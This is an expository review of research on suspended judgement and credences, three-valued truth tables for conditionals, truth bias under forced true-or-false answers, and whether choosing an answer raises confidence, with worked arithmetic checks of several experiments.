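If credences describe all of a person's uncertainty, suspended judgement should correspond to some range of credences. Limiting it to a credence of exactly 0.5 is too narrow. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) describes a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. The credence that a given ticket will win should be slightly above 0.5, but a sensible person would still suspend judgement about whether it will win.

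The threshold view lets a person believe p without being certain of it. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a person believes p if their credence is at least 0.95, disbelieves it if their credence is at most 0.05, and suspends judgement in between. This fits ordinary speech fairly well but runs into a well-known problem with lotteries. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. The person's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so they believe it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. If people should also believe whatever follows from their beliefs taken together, this person should believe that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Any higher threshold below 1 has the same problem if the lottery is large enough.

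One solution is to deny that believing each of several claims always amounts to believing them all together. That is easy to accept here, since the risk of error grows with each claim added. Another is to raise the threshold for belief to 1, so that people believe only what they are certain of and suspend judgement on everything else they consider. del Rio objects that he believes it is 5:26 pm although he would not bet his life on it to win a penny. He also points out that conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1, so on this view nobody who updates by that rule could lose a belief. Some defenders reply that a person can be certain of the time for the purpose of going to lunch but not for a deadly bet. This keeps the threshold at 1, but then there is no simple answer to whether the person believes it is 5:26.

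Friedman has an argument that pushes the threshold up without any lottery, and del Rio endorses it. If you have no evidence about many unrelated propositions, it seems reasonable to suspend judgement on each one, on whether they are all true and on whether at least one is. But with ten independent propositions, each with a credence of 0.5, the credence that all are true is about 0.001 and the credence that at least one is true is about 0.999. With enough propositions, these credences will fall outside any range for suspended judgement that stops short of 0 and 1. A threshold theorist can deny that one should suspend judgement on whether at least one is true. Someone who knows that the propositions are independent and has a credence of 0.5 in each has good reason to expect at least one to be true, just as they would expect at least one head from ten fair coins. The argument is more convincing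 for someone who has no such credences.

Friedman also argued that suspension can't be any range of precise credences, even the widest. A table could have so many exact lengths that nobody can give each one a credence above 0 without the total exceeding 1. Some lengths must therefore get 0, although without evidence it seems permissible to suspend judgement about each. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, replies that this argument treats two kinds of missing evidence as one. Philo has a ticket but doesn't know what it is for or whether it could win anything. Sophie knows that her ticket is in a lottery with one winner and more tickets than even an infinite list could contain. Plausibly, anyone in Philo's position may suspend judgement, but only Sophie's detailed knowledge of the possibilities forces credences of 0.

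If a person's credence is represented by a set of probabilities, suspending judgement could mean having a credence that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Del Rio objects that this rules out comparisons people can plainly make. Philo could suspend judgement about the mystery ticket and still be more confident that a particular ticket in a million-ticket raffle will lose than that the mystery ticket will win. But some probability functions in his set would assign probability 1 to the mystery ticket winning, so the set as a whole could not support that comparison.

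Friedman thinks suspension of judgement is an attitude in its own right. She observes that we call people agnostic about whether God exists, not agnostic that God exists, which suggests that the attitude concerns a question. Others think suspension is a belief about oneself, such as that one does not know whether p is true. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, notes that philosophers use "agnosticism", "withholding" and "suspension of judgement" as if they all named one state.

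The lottery cases give good reason to think that credences alone do not determine whether someone has suspended judgement. Two people can both have a credence of 0.999 that a ticket will lose, while one believes it will lose and the other suspends judgement until the draw. Changing the answer format could therefore change how many people make up their minds without changing anyone's credence, so an experiment on answer formats has to measure suspension of judgement and credence separately.

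### What an answer format should do to a credence

By the rule of conditionalisation, learning something should leave your credence in p unchanged if you were equally likely to learn it whether p was true or false. Learning which answers a form allows normally meets this condition. Suppose your credence that a bent coin under a cup shows heads is 0.7, and someone hands you a form with only two boxes, "true" and "false". The printer chose the boxes before the toss, so you had the same chance, say 40%, of getting this form whether the coin landed heads or tails. Your new credence is 0.7 × 0.4 divided by (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4), which is 0.28/0.40, or 0.7. It should also be 0.7 if the form has an "unknown" box. The same holds if you represent your uncertainty with a set of probabilities, because each probability in the set stays the same.

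This standard applies to people's credences, not to the boxes they tick. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "don't know" scores zero. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that a statement is true should tick "don't know", because ticking "true" has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. Without the "don't know" box, they may tick "true" instead, but their credence should still be 0.7.

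An answer format carries evidence if whoever chose it knew something about the answer. For example, a quiz writer might leave out "don't know" for 60% of true statements but only 30% of false ones. A reader who knows this habit and starts with a credence of 0.7 that a statement is true should move to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.09), or about 0.82, on seeing only "true" and "false" as options. An offer to bet can also be evidence if the person making it knows something about the answer.

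"Cannot be determined" needs separate treatment, because it can be a correct answer and not just a report of ignorance. Suppose a logic puzzle asks whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and a solver gives a credence of 0.5 to "it must be true", 0.2 to "it must be false" and 0.3 to "cannot be determined". If a trustworthy puzzle-setter offers only the first two answers, the solver can reasonably infer that the third is wrong. The credence in "it must be true" should then rise to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. An experimenter who removed this option and saw confidence rise would not have found a mistake. (Spreading credence evenly over whichever answers a form happens to list would be another matter.)

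Having to choose might also make people think harder and remember something relevant. They should then update their credences on what they remembered, and if it was good evidence, their answers should become more accurate as well as more confident. The benchmark is therefore clearest when the answer format provides no information and people have nothing more to recall. Someone whose credence in heads rises from 0.7 to 0.8 only because they ticked "true" has made an error, even if the coin does show heads.

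## Whether people's own judgements follow three-valued tables

Psychologists have tested whether people untrained in logic judge sentences according to any of the logicians' tables, and much of this work concerns the word "if". Suppose somebody draws a chip from a bag and says, "If the chip is square, then it is black." The chip turns out to be round. In classical logic the sentence is true, because "if A then C" means "not A, or C". In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason observed that people often don't judge such a sentence true.

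| The chip is | Classical logic | A common answer |
|---|---|---|
| square and black | true | true |
| square and white | false | false |
| round and black | true | irrelevant |
| round and white | true | irrelevant |

Psychologists came to call the right-hand column the defective truth table. They assumed that "if" has its classical meaning, so the "irrelevant" answers seemed to show that people didn't fully grasp it (Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues, *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables*, 2018). *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) traces the name to the historians of logic William and Martha Kneale, who used it in 1962 for a table with gaps, not as a judgement of anyone's reasoning. The philosopher W. V. Quine had already suggested in 1950 that when the "if" part is false, it is as if nobody had asserted the conditional.

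### A conditional as a bet

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of probability as degree of belief, had explained the gaps three decades before Wason found them. In a 1936 paper he compared a conditional to a bet. Suppose Ruth bets Tom that if the chip is square, it is black. She wins if it is square and black, and loses if it is square and white. If it is round, the bet is off and she gets her money back. De Finetti called the conditional true, false and "null" in these three cases, and later preferred "void" to "null".

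His full table also covers conditionals whose own parts are void.

| | "Then" part true | "Then" part void | "Then" part false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"If" part true** | true | void | false |
| **"If" part void** | void | void | void |
| **"If" part false** | void | void | void |

The bet connects this table to probability. In the version that *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) describes, Ruth pays a price x and receives 1 if she wins, 0 if she loses and x if the bet is off. Suppose the bag holds three square black chips, one square white chip, two round black chips and one round white chip. The price is fair if it equals the average amount she gets back:

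x = 3/7 × 1 + 1/7 × 0 + 3/7 × x

The solution is x = 3/4, the share of the square chips that are black, or the conditional probability of "black" given "square". The round chips don't affect it. On the classical reading, the sentence has a probability of 6/7, because only the square white chip makes it false. Égré and colleagues get de Finetti's figure without involving money. They ask how likely the conditional is to be true, given that it is either true or false.

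Guy Politzer and colleagues asked French participants about this bag of chips in 2010. More than 60% gave the conditional probability, both for the sentence being true and for the bet being won. More than half said that a round chip made the sentence neither true nor false and the bet neither won nor lost. But 28% said that a round chip made the sentence false, while only 10% said that the bet was lost. In *Understanding Conditionals in the East* (2018), Nakamura, Shao and colleagues repeated the study with 372 Chinese and Japanese students. These students also treated the round chips as leaving both the sentence and the bet undecided. They were more inclined than the French to count all seven chips, giving a probability of 3/7 instead of 3/4, especially for the bet.

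### Judging a chip through a filter

These participants could judge each part of the sentence as true or false. Baratgin and colleagues wanted to know what people do when a part is uncertain, so they hid some of the information. They showed 155 French-speaking students and 58 Japanese students pictures of chips, some through a filter that concealed the colour, a device that blurred the shape, or both. Colour and shape could each be clearly one thing, clearly the other, or hidden, which made nine combinations. For each one, participants chose between "certainly true", "certainly false" and "neither true nor false".

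The researchers compared the answers with nine three-valued logics. All nine make a conditional void when its "if" part is false, but they differ when the "if" part is void. Suppose the chip is clearly white but its shape is blurred. "If the chip is square, then it is black" is then false in the logics of Cooper and Farrell, but void in de Finetti's. De Finetti's answer is more cautious, since the chip may turn out to be round, which would make the sentence void in all three logics.

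The researchers first used the fully visible chips to find out how each participant understood the word in question. They then checked which logic's table came closest to that person's nine answers, allowing one deviation. De Finetti's "and" and "or" follow the strong Kleene tables, so for these two words a match with his system is also a match with Kleene's.

| Word | Participants | Expected answers for visible chips | Of those, matched de Finetti's table | Matched, as a share of everyone |
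|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 54 French | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| and | 101 French | 98% | 83% | 81% |
| and | 58 Japanese | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| or | 101 French | 73% | 58% | 43% |
| if | 58 Japanese | 38% | 100% | 38% |
| if and only if | 58 Japanese | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Baratgin and colleagues conclude that de Finetti's system fits best. But the perfect score for "if" covers only 22 of the 58 people. Of the other 36, 13 took "if" to mean "and", so a round chip made the sentence false for them, and 18 took it to mean "if and only if". In an earlier French experiment, slightly under 60% of the people who gave de Finetti's answers for visible chips also followed his table for the hidden ones.

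The choice of logics to compare also matters. The researchers included only logics in which a conditional with a false "if" part is neither true nor false, so Kleene's and Łukasiewicz's conditionals were not among the nine. Two of the nine have the same tables as de Finetti's for all the words tested and differ only in having extra connectives. The researchers preferred de Finetti's because they found little sign that people use those connectives.

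The evidence is stronger for the way people handle missing information. Most participants who misread "if" as "and" still applied the strong Kleene table for "and" when part of the chip was hidden. But every compound sentence in the experiment joined a shape to a colour, and the two could vary independently. Nobody had to judge a sentence with related parts, such as "The chip is square or it is not square", which Kleene's tables wrongly treat as unknown when the shape is hidden. Baratgin and colleagues say that people are never ignorant of such trivial truths.

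### Two uses of "neither"

Every participant chose "neither true nor false" for "The chip is square" when the chip was blurred, although a blurred chip is still either square or round, so the statement was literally either true or false. They apparently meant that they could not tell, and the researchers acknowledge that the option worked rather like "other".

People also used the same answer for the conditional when they could plainly see that the chip was round. Removing the filter would show whether a blurred chip is square, but looking longer at a round chip would not show whether "If the chip is square, then it is black" is true. Baratgin and colleagues describe both cases as ignorance, which fits the first much better than the second. Like Dubois, they do not regard the third value as a truth value on a par with the other two.

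*Neither True nor False* (2026), a study of how language models handle sentences about groups, distinguishes "neither" from "unknown". If some hearts are red and others are not, "The hearts were red" seems to be neither true nor false, even though the reader has all the facts. The study therefore offered "neither" as an answer and deliberately avoided "unknown". By the same reasoning, someone who ticks "neither" for a visible round chip is not reporting an unknown value.

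### Doubts about the void answer

People also answer "irrelevant" less often than accounts of a defective table suggest. Schroyens (2007), in *Issues in Reasoning about Iffy Propositions*, combined the results of many experiments. When participants could answer "irrelevant", most did so only when both parts of the conditional were false and the case was described without the word "not", as in "round and white". "Irrelevant" made up 74% of answers for those cases, but 39% when the description used "not", as in "not square and not black". When only the "if" part was false, the shares were 43% without "not" and 27% with it.

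Schroyens also compared tasks with and without the third answer, "irrelevant". When both parts were false and the description used "not", people accepted the case 88% of the time in two-answer tasks but only 49% of the time in three-answer tasks. Rejections stayed at about 12%, so nearly all the "irrelevant" answers seem to have replaced acceptances. The answer format may not be the cause, because the questions also differed. The two-answer tasks asked whether a case was possible if the sentence was true, while the three-answer tasks asked whether the case made the sentence true.

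A more direct challenge comes from experiments in which people know something that bears on the conditional. Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Evidence for the Jeffrey Table*, told students about a bat that can fly and asked them to judge "If the animal is a sparrow, then it can fly". This sentence is void under de Finetti's table because the animal is not a sparrow. Of 46 students, 30 called it true, 14 chose "neither true nor false" and 2 called it false. When "rat" replaced "sparrow", 42 called the sentence false. "Neither" was a minority answer for all eight sentences in the experiment.

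The answers followed how credible people found each sentence, averaging 80% for the sparrow and 4% for the rat. This fits a proposal by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who replaced "void" in de Finetti's table with the conditional probability. In a separate experiment, 80 students learned that someone had drawn a square card, and rated how credible it was that if the card was round, it was red. Their ratings were higher when 90 of the 100 round cards in the pack were red than when 60 were. Nobody answered 100%, the answer required by classical logic whenever the "if" part is false. Wang and Zhu suggest that people answered "neither" in the older experiments because they had no information about how likely a square chip was to be black.

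Skovgaard-Olsen, Collins and Klauer, in *Possible Worlds Truth Table Task*, compared four models and found that de Finetti's table fitted worst. Participants first saw pairs of photographs, such as a kitchen with a fruit bowl and a railway station with a warning sign. Later, with only the kitchen on the screen, they judged the claim that if the picture was of the station, there was a warning sign in it, as "true", "false" or "neither". The best-fitting model came from the theory that a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in the most similar situation in which its "if" part holds.

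In their second experiment, 102 of 222 participants consistently took such sentences to be about the missing photograph and usually judged them by what it showed. The others usually judged the "then" part by the photograph on the screen, and about half of them said they imagined it as the other place. The winning model had an advantage because only its predictions depended on which photograph each person had in mind. Showing the photographs in pairs also encourages people to think of the absent one. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against de Finetti's table as a general account of "if" than for the theory that beat it.

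### True, or only well supported

Many of the students who called the sparrow sentence true did not think it was certain. One explanation is that people use "true" to mean "well supported". *The importance of being earnest*, a study in the journal Glossa Psycholinguistics, separated being true from being well supported with a story about a dice game. Anna and Kate each roll a total between 2 and 12, and the loser has to drive home from a party. Their friend Sue sees only Anna's roll before making a statement that will be true if Anna wins.

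Anna's roll determines how much evidence Sue has. The chance that Sue's statement is true is 12.5% if Anna rolls a 4, 50% if she rolls a 7 and 87.5% if she rolls a 10. Anna loses at once if she rolls a 2 and wins at once if she rolls a 12. Participants then learned how the game ended, so Sue's statement could turn out to be a lucky guess (Anna's 4 beats Kate's 2) or a sensible prediction that failed (Anna's 10 loses to Kate's 12).

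Each participant answered one of six questions about Sue, either with yes or no or on a seven-point scale from "Definitely NOT" to "Definitely YES". The results come from the 1,069 people who passed all the comprehension checks. Only the outcome mattered when people were asked whether the statement was true, the answer was correct or Sue was right. They accepted the lucky guess as true and rejected the sensible prediction. Ratings of whether Sue was trustworthy, or her statement natural, rose steadily as her evidence got stronger. Ratings of whether she was "justified" also depended on the outcome, and rose sharply only when her evidence was conclusive.

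So "true" does not simply mean "well supported", at least when people know the facts. No fact about the bat settles the sparrow sentence in the same way, so people may judge it by how credible they find it.

The yes-or-no answers and the seven-point scale produced nearly the same pattern, although the scale needed fewer participants to show it. These participants already knew who had won, so the result doesn't show that a two-answer form is harmless when people are uncertain. Someone who has to answer "true" or "false" after Anna rolls a 10, but before Kate rolls, can rely only on the 87.5% chance.

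## Forced true-or-false answers and the bias towards "true"

When people can't tell whether a statement is true, they tend to call it true. Psychologists call this truth bias, a tendency to judge statements or speakers truthful more often than the evidence warrants. One possible explanation is that people cannot understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment. Another is that undecided people who have to answer guess "true" because most of what they hear is true. Psychologists have tried to find out which explanation is right by adding "unsure" to the permitted answers.

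### Believing first or deciding first

Descartes thought a person can understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) turned this disagreement into two psychological accounts and compared them to two libraries.

The Cartesian library puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so a new book has no tag until the librarian has read it. The Spinozan library saves effort by tagging only fiction, so a new novel looks like non-fiction until somebody reads and tags it. Once the librarians have read and tagged the new books, both libraries classify every book correctly. But if someone interrupts them and asks about an unread novel, the Cartesian librarian doesn't know what it is, while the Spinozan librarian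 calls it non-fiction.

On the Spinozan account, nobody can start out undecided about a statement they understand. If so, distracting people while they learn whether a statement is true or false should cause errors only with false statements, which they would go on believing.

### Gilbert's experiments

In the first experiment, 35 female students at the University of Texas tried to learn words that they thought came from Hopi, a Native American language. A screen showed a sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after this word appeared, and they had to press a button as fast as possible. Later they answered on-screen questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

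| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences identified as true | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences identified as false | 55% | 35% |
| True sentences mistaken for false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences mistaken for true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption affected correct answers differently for true and false sentences (p = .028). The corresponding result for mistakes was weaker (p = .06).

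The second experiment used videos of smiling men. Before or after each face, the screen showed whether the man's happiness was real. The women taking part later had to call each smile true or false. Interruption raised correct answers from 60% to 65% for true smiles, but lowered them from 65% to 35% for false ones. Learning in advance that a smile was false didn't help, which Gilbert and colleagues took as a sign that people cannot choose to begin with disbelief.

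These figures are also consistent with guessing. The women had only two answers to choose from, so if they correctly identified 35% of the false smiles after an interruption, they called the other 65% true. They also called 65% of the true smiles true. As a group, they showed no memory of which smiles were which and answered "true" about two times in three. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 18 women who each judged four interrupted faces.

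A third experiment had no interruptions. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. Speed-reading a false statement about ten seconds before judging it lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 75.5%. For true statements, speed-reading raised accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. Familiarity might explain this, since people tend to rate repeated statements as truer. Gilbert and colleagues replied that students who had judged a statement the first time, instead of speed-reading it, did better the second time, but those students also had an earlier answer to remember.

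Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, extended the work to decisions with more at stake. People who read false information about a criminal defendant while distracted used it when choosing a sentence. This is harder to attribute to the answer format, because they were not choosing between "true" and "false". Still, someone who can't remember whether a damaging detail was false might give it some weight without believing it.

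### Did the students guess?

The Hopi test had four buttons: "true", "false", "no information" and "never seen", although critics often describe the early experiments as forced choices. None of the buttons meant "unsure". "No information" was for sentences that the computer had never marked as true or false. A student who remembered that a sentence had been marked, but not whether it was marked true or false, had no suitable button.

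Gilbert and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that such students guessed "true". First, when students wrongly claimed to recognise sentences they had never seen, they called those sentences false more often than true (8% against 3%). Second, uncertainty should have made students hesitate, but they took no longer to answer about interrupted sentences than about others (4.2 seconds on average against 4.9).

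Neither reply rules out guessing. People may guess differently about a sentence they remember seeing than about an unfamiliar one, and they can guess quickly. The researchers thought that asking people how confident they were had serious problems, so they used hesitation instead, and the experiment has no direct measure of uncertainty.

In a doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection*, Street (2013) repeated the Hopi experiment. People who had no "unsure" button were more likely to report never having seen the interrupted false sentences than any other kind of sentence. Gilbert and colleagues had found no such increase in forgetting after interruptions, though they had combined true and false sentences. Street concluded that the design could not properly test either account.

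### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose someone hears 100 statements, half of them true. They know that 30 are true and that 30 are false, and have no idea about the other 40. If they have to answer "true" or "false" and guess "true" three quarters of the time, they will call 30 + 30 = 60 of the 100 statements true. If they can answer "unsure" about the 40, they will call 30 statements true and 30 false, so half of their true-or-false answers will be "true". The truth bias disappears, although the person's knowledge and beliefs are the same in both cases.

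Now suppose a distraction leaves the person knowing only 20 true and 20 false statements, and unsure of 60. If they have to answer "true" or "false", they will call 65 statements true, the 20 they know and 45 they guess, so the distraction seems to have made them more gullible. If they can also answer "unsure", they will do so for 60 statements and call 20 of the other 40 true, which is still 50%. On this explanation, distraction should increase the truth bias only when people have to choose between "true" and "false".

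In ordinary life people tell the truth much more often than they lie, so someone who has to guess about a stranger will usually do better by guessing "true". Street and colleagues' informed Cartesian account holds that people start undecided and use what they know about the situation if they have to guess. This also explains why police officers tend to judge that suspects are lying. On the strict Spinozan account, people would first believe a statement regardless of the situation.

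### "Unsure" during a statement and after it

Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, tested this by having people judge whether speakers were lying. Participants had to answer as soon as a speaker began, and could change their answer as they heard more. Those who could choose only "lie" or "truth" leaned towards "truth" at the start, as the Spinozan account predicts. There was no early bias among those who could also answer "unsure". In Street's thesis, which reports the same pattern, people often answered "unsure" early on and moved to "truth" or "lie" as the statement continued.

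Street and Richardson had already found the opposite in *Are You Hiding Something From Me?* (2014), where people answered after hearing the whole statement. Seventy-nine students watched people describe visits to foreign countries, half of which were made up. The 39 who could answer only "truth" or "lie" chose "truth" 54% of the time and "lie" 46%. The 40 who could also answer "unsure" chose "truth" 50% of the time, "lie" 33% and "unsure" 17%. Without the "unsure" answers, the second group's share of "truth" is 50/83, or 60%. The third answer therefore increased the measured truth bias, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .043).

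The students chose "truth" no more often than before, so they hadn't become more trusting. Most of the "unsure" answers had replaced "lie". Street and Richardson suggest that students may have avoided calling someone a liar when they could answer "unsure", or that those who had to choose may have taken their own uncertainty as a sign of lying.

So an "unsure" option doesn't reliably remove truth bias. It lowers the measured bias if it mainly replaces "true" answers and raises it if it mainly replaces "false" ones. Street explains the conflicting results by suggesting that people who have heard almost nothing rely on general expectations, such as that most people are honest, while people who have heard everything and still can't decide may treat that difficulty as evidence. This is plausible, but Street proposed it after seeing the results.

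### Street and Kingstone's experiment

Neither study distracted its participants, so a defender of the Spinozan account could say they had enough spare attention to correct their first belief. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, therefore added an "unsure" option to a version of Gilbert's procedure.

Students at a Canadian university watched 20 silent eight-second clips of people talking. After each clip, the word "Lie" or "Truth" appeared for three seconds. For eight of the clips, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the student had to press the space bar quickly. A memory test then showed a still picture of the speaker from 16 of the clips, including the eight with a tone. Students had to remember which word had followed the clip, not judge whether the person looked honest. Random assignment gave 42 students two possible answers,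 "lie" and "truth", and gave 39 students "unsure" as well.

Students with two answers chose "truth" for 56% of the speakers they had learned about while distracted, and for 47% of the others (p = .011). For students with three answers, the averages were 51% and 48%, leaving out "unsure", and the difference was not significant (p = .404). Street and Kingstone report a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of the tone depended on the answer format, F(1, 79) = 5.77, p = .019. The partial eta squared was 0.07, usually considered a medium-sized effect.

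These figures don't quite fit together. A rise of nine points in one group and three in the other would give an F of only about 1.5, which is far from significant. The reported F fits if the 51% and 48% are swapped, so that distraction slightly lowered the share of "truth" answers in the three-answer group. The minus sign in that group's test, t(38) = −0.84, also suggests a decrease, so the averages in the manuscript are probably swapped. If they are correct as printed, the experiment does not show that the answer format changed the effect of distraction.

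### Can so few "unsure" answers explain the difference?

Only about 10% of the answers in the three-answer group (roughly 60 of 624) were "unsure". Street and Kingstone left these out and calculated the share of "truth" answers among the rest. It is worth checking whether so few "unsure" answers could have removed the bias.

With two answers, students gave 56 "truth" and 44 "lie" answers for every 100 distracted trials. Suppose students with three answers would have answered the same way, except with ten of the "truth" answers changed to "unsure". That leaves 46 "truth" answers out of 90, or 51%, so the bias almost disappears. But if only three quarters of the "unsure" answers replaced "truth", as in the earlier example, and the rest replaced "lie", the share of "truth" answers is still 54%.

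The 10% of answers that were "unsure" can therefore remove the bias only if nearly all of them replaced "truth". Street and Kingstone do report that the option reduced "truth" answers but not "lie" answers. Alternatively, students may have used "unsure" mainly after distractions, as they would if distraction caused the uncertainty. If 20% of the answers on those trials were "unsure" and three quarters of them replaced "truth", 41 of the remaining 80 answers would be "truth", again 51%. Guessing can explain the result only if one of these patterns occurred.

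The effect is also small. Each student had eight distracted trials, so a rise of nine percentage points is less than one extra "truth" answer per person. Each group had only about 40 people, so a larger study could easily find a much weaker effect of the answer format.

Leaving out "unsure" answers raises a further problem, because distraction might produce a faint belief. A student with a faint belief might tick "truth" when there are two answers and "unsure" when there are three, and the experiment can't distinguish this student from one who has no belief and guesses. The experiment does count against the strict Spinozan account, on which a false statement looks the same as a true one until someone tags it as false. A student who hasn't yet tagged the statement should have no particular reason to choose "unsure".

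Defenders could also say that people believe unconsciously even when they report being unsure. Street and Kingstone reply that Gilbert's evidence also came from explicit answers, so dismissing such answers would remove the theory's original support. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out unconscious belief. Mandelbaum (2014), a philosopher who defends the Spinozan account, thinks people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false. *Belief*, a more recent defence, points to evidence that people later reason from claims they accepted while distracted. Such evidence is more relevant to whether they believed those claims than which button they pressed.

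### Separating memory from guesses

Researchers can also estimate guessing from the pattern of people's mistakes, without comparing answer formats. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed 208 people 60 claims about invented products. Most claims carried a badge saying that a consumer institute had found them true or false, and 12 had no badge. Three quarters of the badges said "true" for one group and "false" for the other. Besides "true" and "false", people could answer at the test that a claim was new or had had no badge.

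The researchers used a statistical model that breaks each answer into steps. A person may recognise the claim and remember its badge. If they recognise the claim but not the badge, they guess whether it had one, and then whether the badge read "true" or "false". The model estimates the probability of each step from everyone's answers, including those about new claims.

People remembered "true" and "false" badges about equally well, with no significant difference in either group (p = .321). But when they had forgotten a badge and guessed that there had been one, they tended to guess the kind they had seen more often. They guessed "true" 66% to 73% of the time in the mostly true group and 26% to 28% of the time in the mostly false group.

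Guessing alone can make people seem to remember one kind of badge better than the other. By the model's estimates, people in the mostly false group who recognised a false claim remembered its badge 57% of the time. When they had forgotten it, they guessed 75% of the time that there had been a badge, and 74% of those guesses were "false". They were therefore right about 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.75 × 0.74, or 81%, of the false claims they recognised. For true claims, they remembered the badge 61% of the time, so the same calculation gives 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.75 × 0.26, or 69%. Anyone who counted only correct answers would conclude that people remember falsity better, although they remembered both kinds of badge about equally well.

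Nadarevic and Bell did not distract their participants, so their study doesn't repeat the most important part of Gilbert's design. An earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder did use distraction. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) reports that distraction in that experiment impaired memory for both "true" and "false" labels on trivia statements, but only for "true" labels on nonsense statements. The Spinozan account predicts that distraction will impair memory only for "false" labels.

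### What people already know

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov pointed out in 2005 that the Hopi sentences are informative only if they are true. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor leaves almost every other meaning open, so people have little reason to remember it. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives an example that is also informative when false, "Amy is liberal". People who learn that this is false can remember that Amy is conservative, and the Spinozan pattern does not appear. The nonsense words in the Hopi sentences kept students from using what they already knew, but they also made falsehoods unusually easy to forget.

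With familiar subjects, people seem to notice falsehoods without trying. *More than true or false* describes an experiment by Richter and colleagues in which people read statements one word at a time and reported whether the last word was spelled correctly. They took longer to say "yes" when the word made the statement false, although the statement's truth was irrelevant to the task. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check for falsehood only later and with effort. But someone who has never heard of a twyrin can't check a statement about one against what they know.

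Plausibility also affects which mistakes people make. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, adapted the Hopi experiment to claims about the real world. With plausible claims, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse. The opposite happened with implausible claims. This second pattern was weaker in the full study, which Vorms and colleagues published in 2022, where participants had to hold five random digits in mind while learning whether each claim was true. If people believed everything they understood until they corrected it, interrupting the correction should lead them to accept implausible claims too.

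Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, repeated this study with 328 people but without a distraction. They did not find the effect in their planned analysis, which included only claims that people recognised (p = .135), but they did find it when they included all the claims, as Vorms and colleagues had done (p = .005).

They traced the effect mainly to guessing. People who had forgotten the label but thought there had been one guessed "true" 54% to 65% of the time for plausible claims and 29% to 36% for implausible ones. Memory for the labels tended to work against the effect. For implausible claims (for example, that one can marry a dead person in France), people remembered a "true" label better than a "false" one, probably because "true" was more surprising.

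### Apparent belief and confidence

Evidence from several methods suggests that much of what looked like automatic belief was guessing. The two-answer format can make undecided people look like believers, although adding an "unsure" option can also distort the results. The evidence supports the claim that true-or-false records overstate what people believe, but it does not establish that having to choose makes people more confident.

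Neither Gilbert and colleagues nor Street and Kingstone asked people how sure they were. Antes and colleagues say confidence is understudied in this debate. In their experiments, they asked for it separately, on a scale that started at 50% for a guess.

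## Whether choosing an answer raises confidence in it

In most experiments comparing people who chose an answer with people who did not, the choosers were no surer of the answer, and in several they were less sure, although psychologists have often expected choosing to make people surer. But the two groups often reported their confidence in different ways, which can produce a difference even if choosing had no effect on anyone's confidence.

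### Why choosing might make people surer

Choosing an answer might raise confidence in it for at least two reasons. An early version of cognitive dissonance theory held that people come to like an option more once they have chosen it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) proposed that people rely on evidence for the answer they favour and neglect evidence against it.

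They tested this with two-answer questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Their calibration was much better the second time, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they were at least 90% sure of.

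In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence. Only writing a reason against the answer clearly improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, which suggests that people think of one without being asked.

Everyone in these experiments chose an answer, so the results do not show whether choosing affects confidence. Koriat and colleagues thought the one-sided search might begin earlier, when a person leans towards an answer. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that other researchers have had trouble repeating the first result.

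Sieck and colleagues offer a related account. When people are asked whether Shakespeare was born in Stratford-on-Avon or London, they quickly sense which option is more familiar. They search their memory for an explanation of why that option is right, and become confident if the explanation seems good. They never try to explain why the other option might be right, although they could often come up with something fairly convincing.

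In one study, 184 students took a personal finance quiz with two options per question. Some judged the options together, knowing that exactly one was correct. Others rated each option separately, as in a true/false test. Students who rated the options separately were less overconfident. One possible explanation is that overconfidence starts with a feeling of familiarity, which comes before any choice. If so, someone who is free to answer "don't know" could have the same bias.

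Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, studied how people interpret new information while deciding. Someone who leans towards one option tends to read the next piece of information as favouring it. This makes them more confident, so they interpret the following piece with an even stronger bias.

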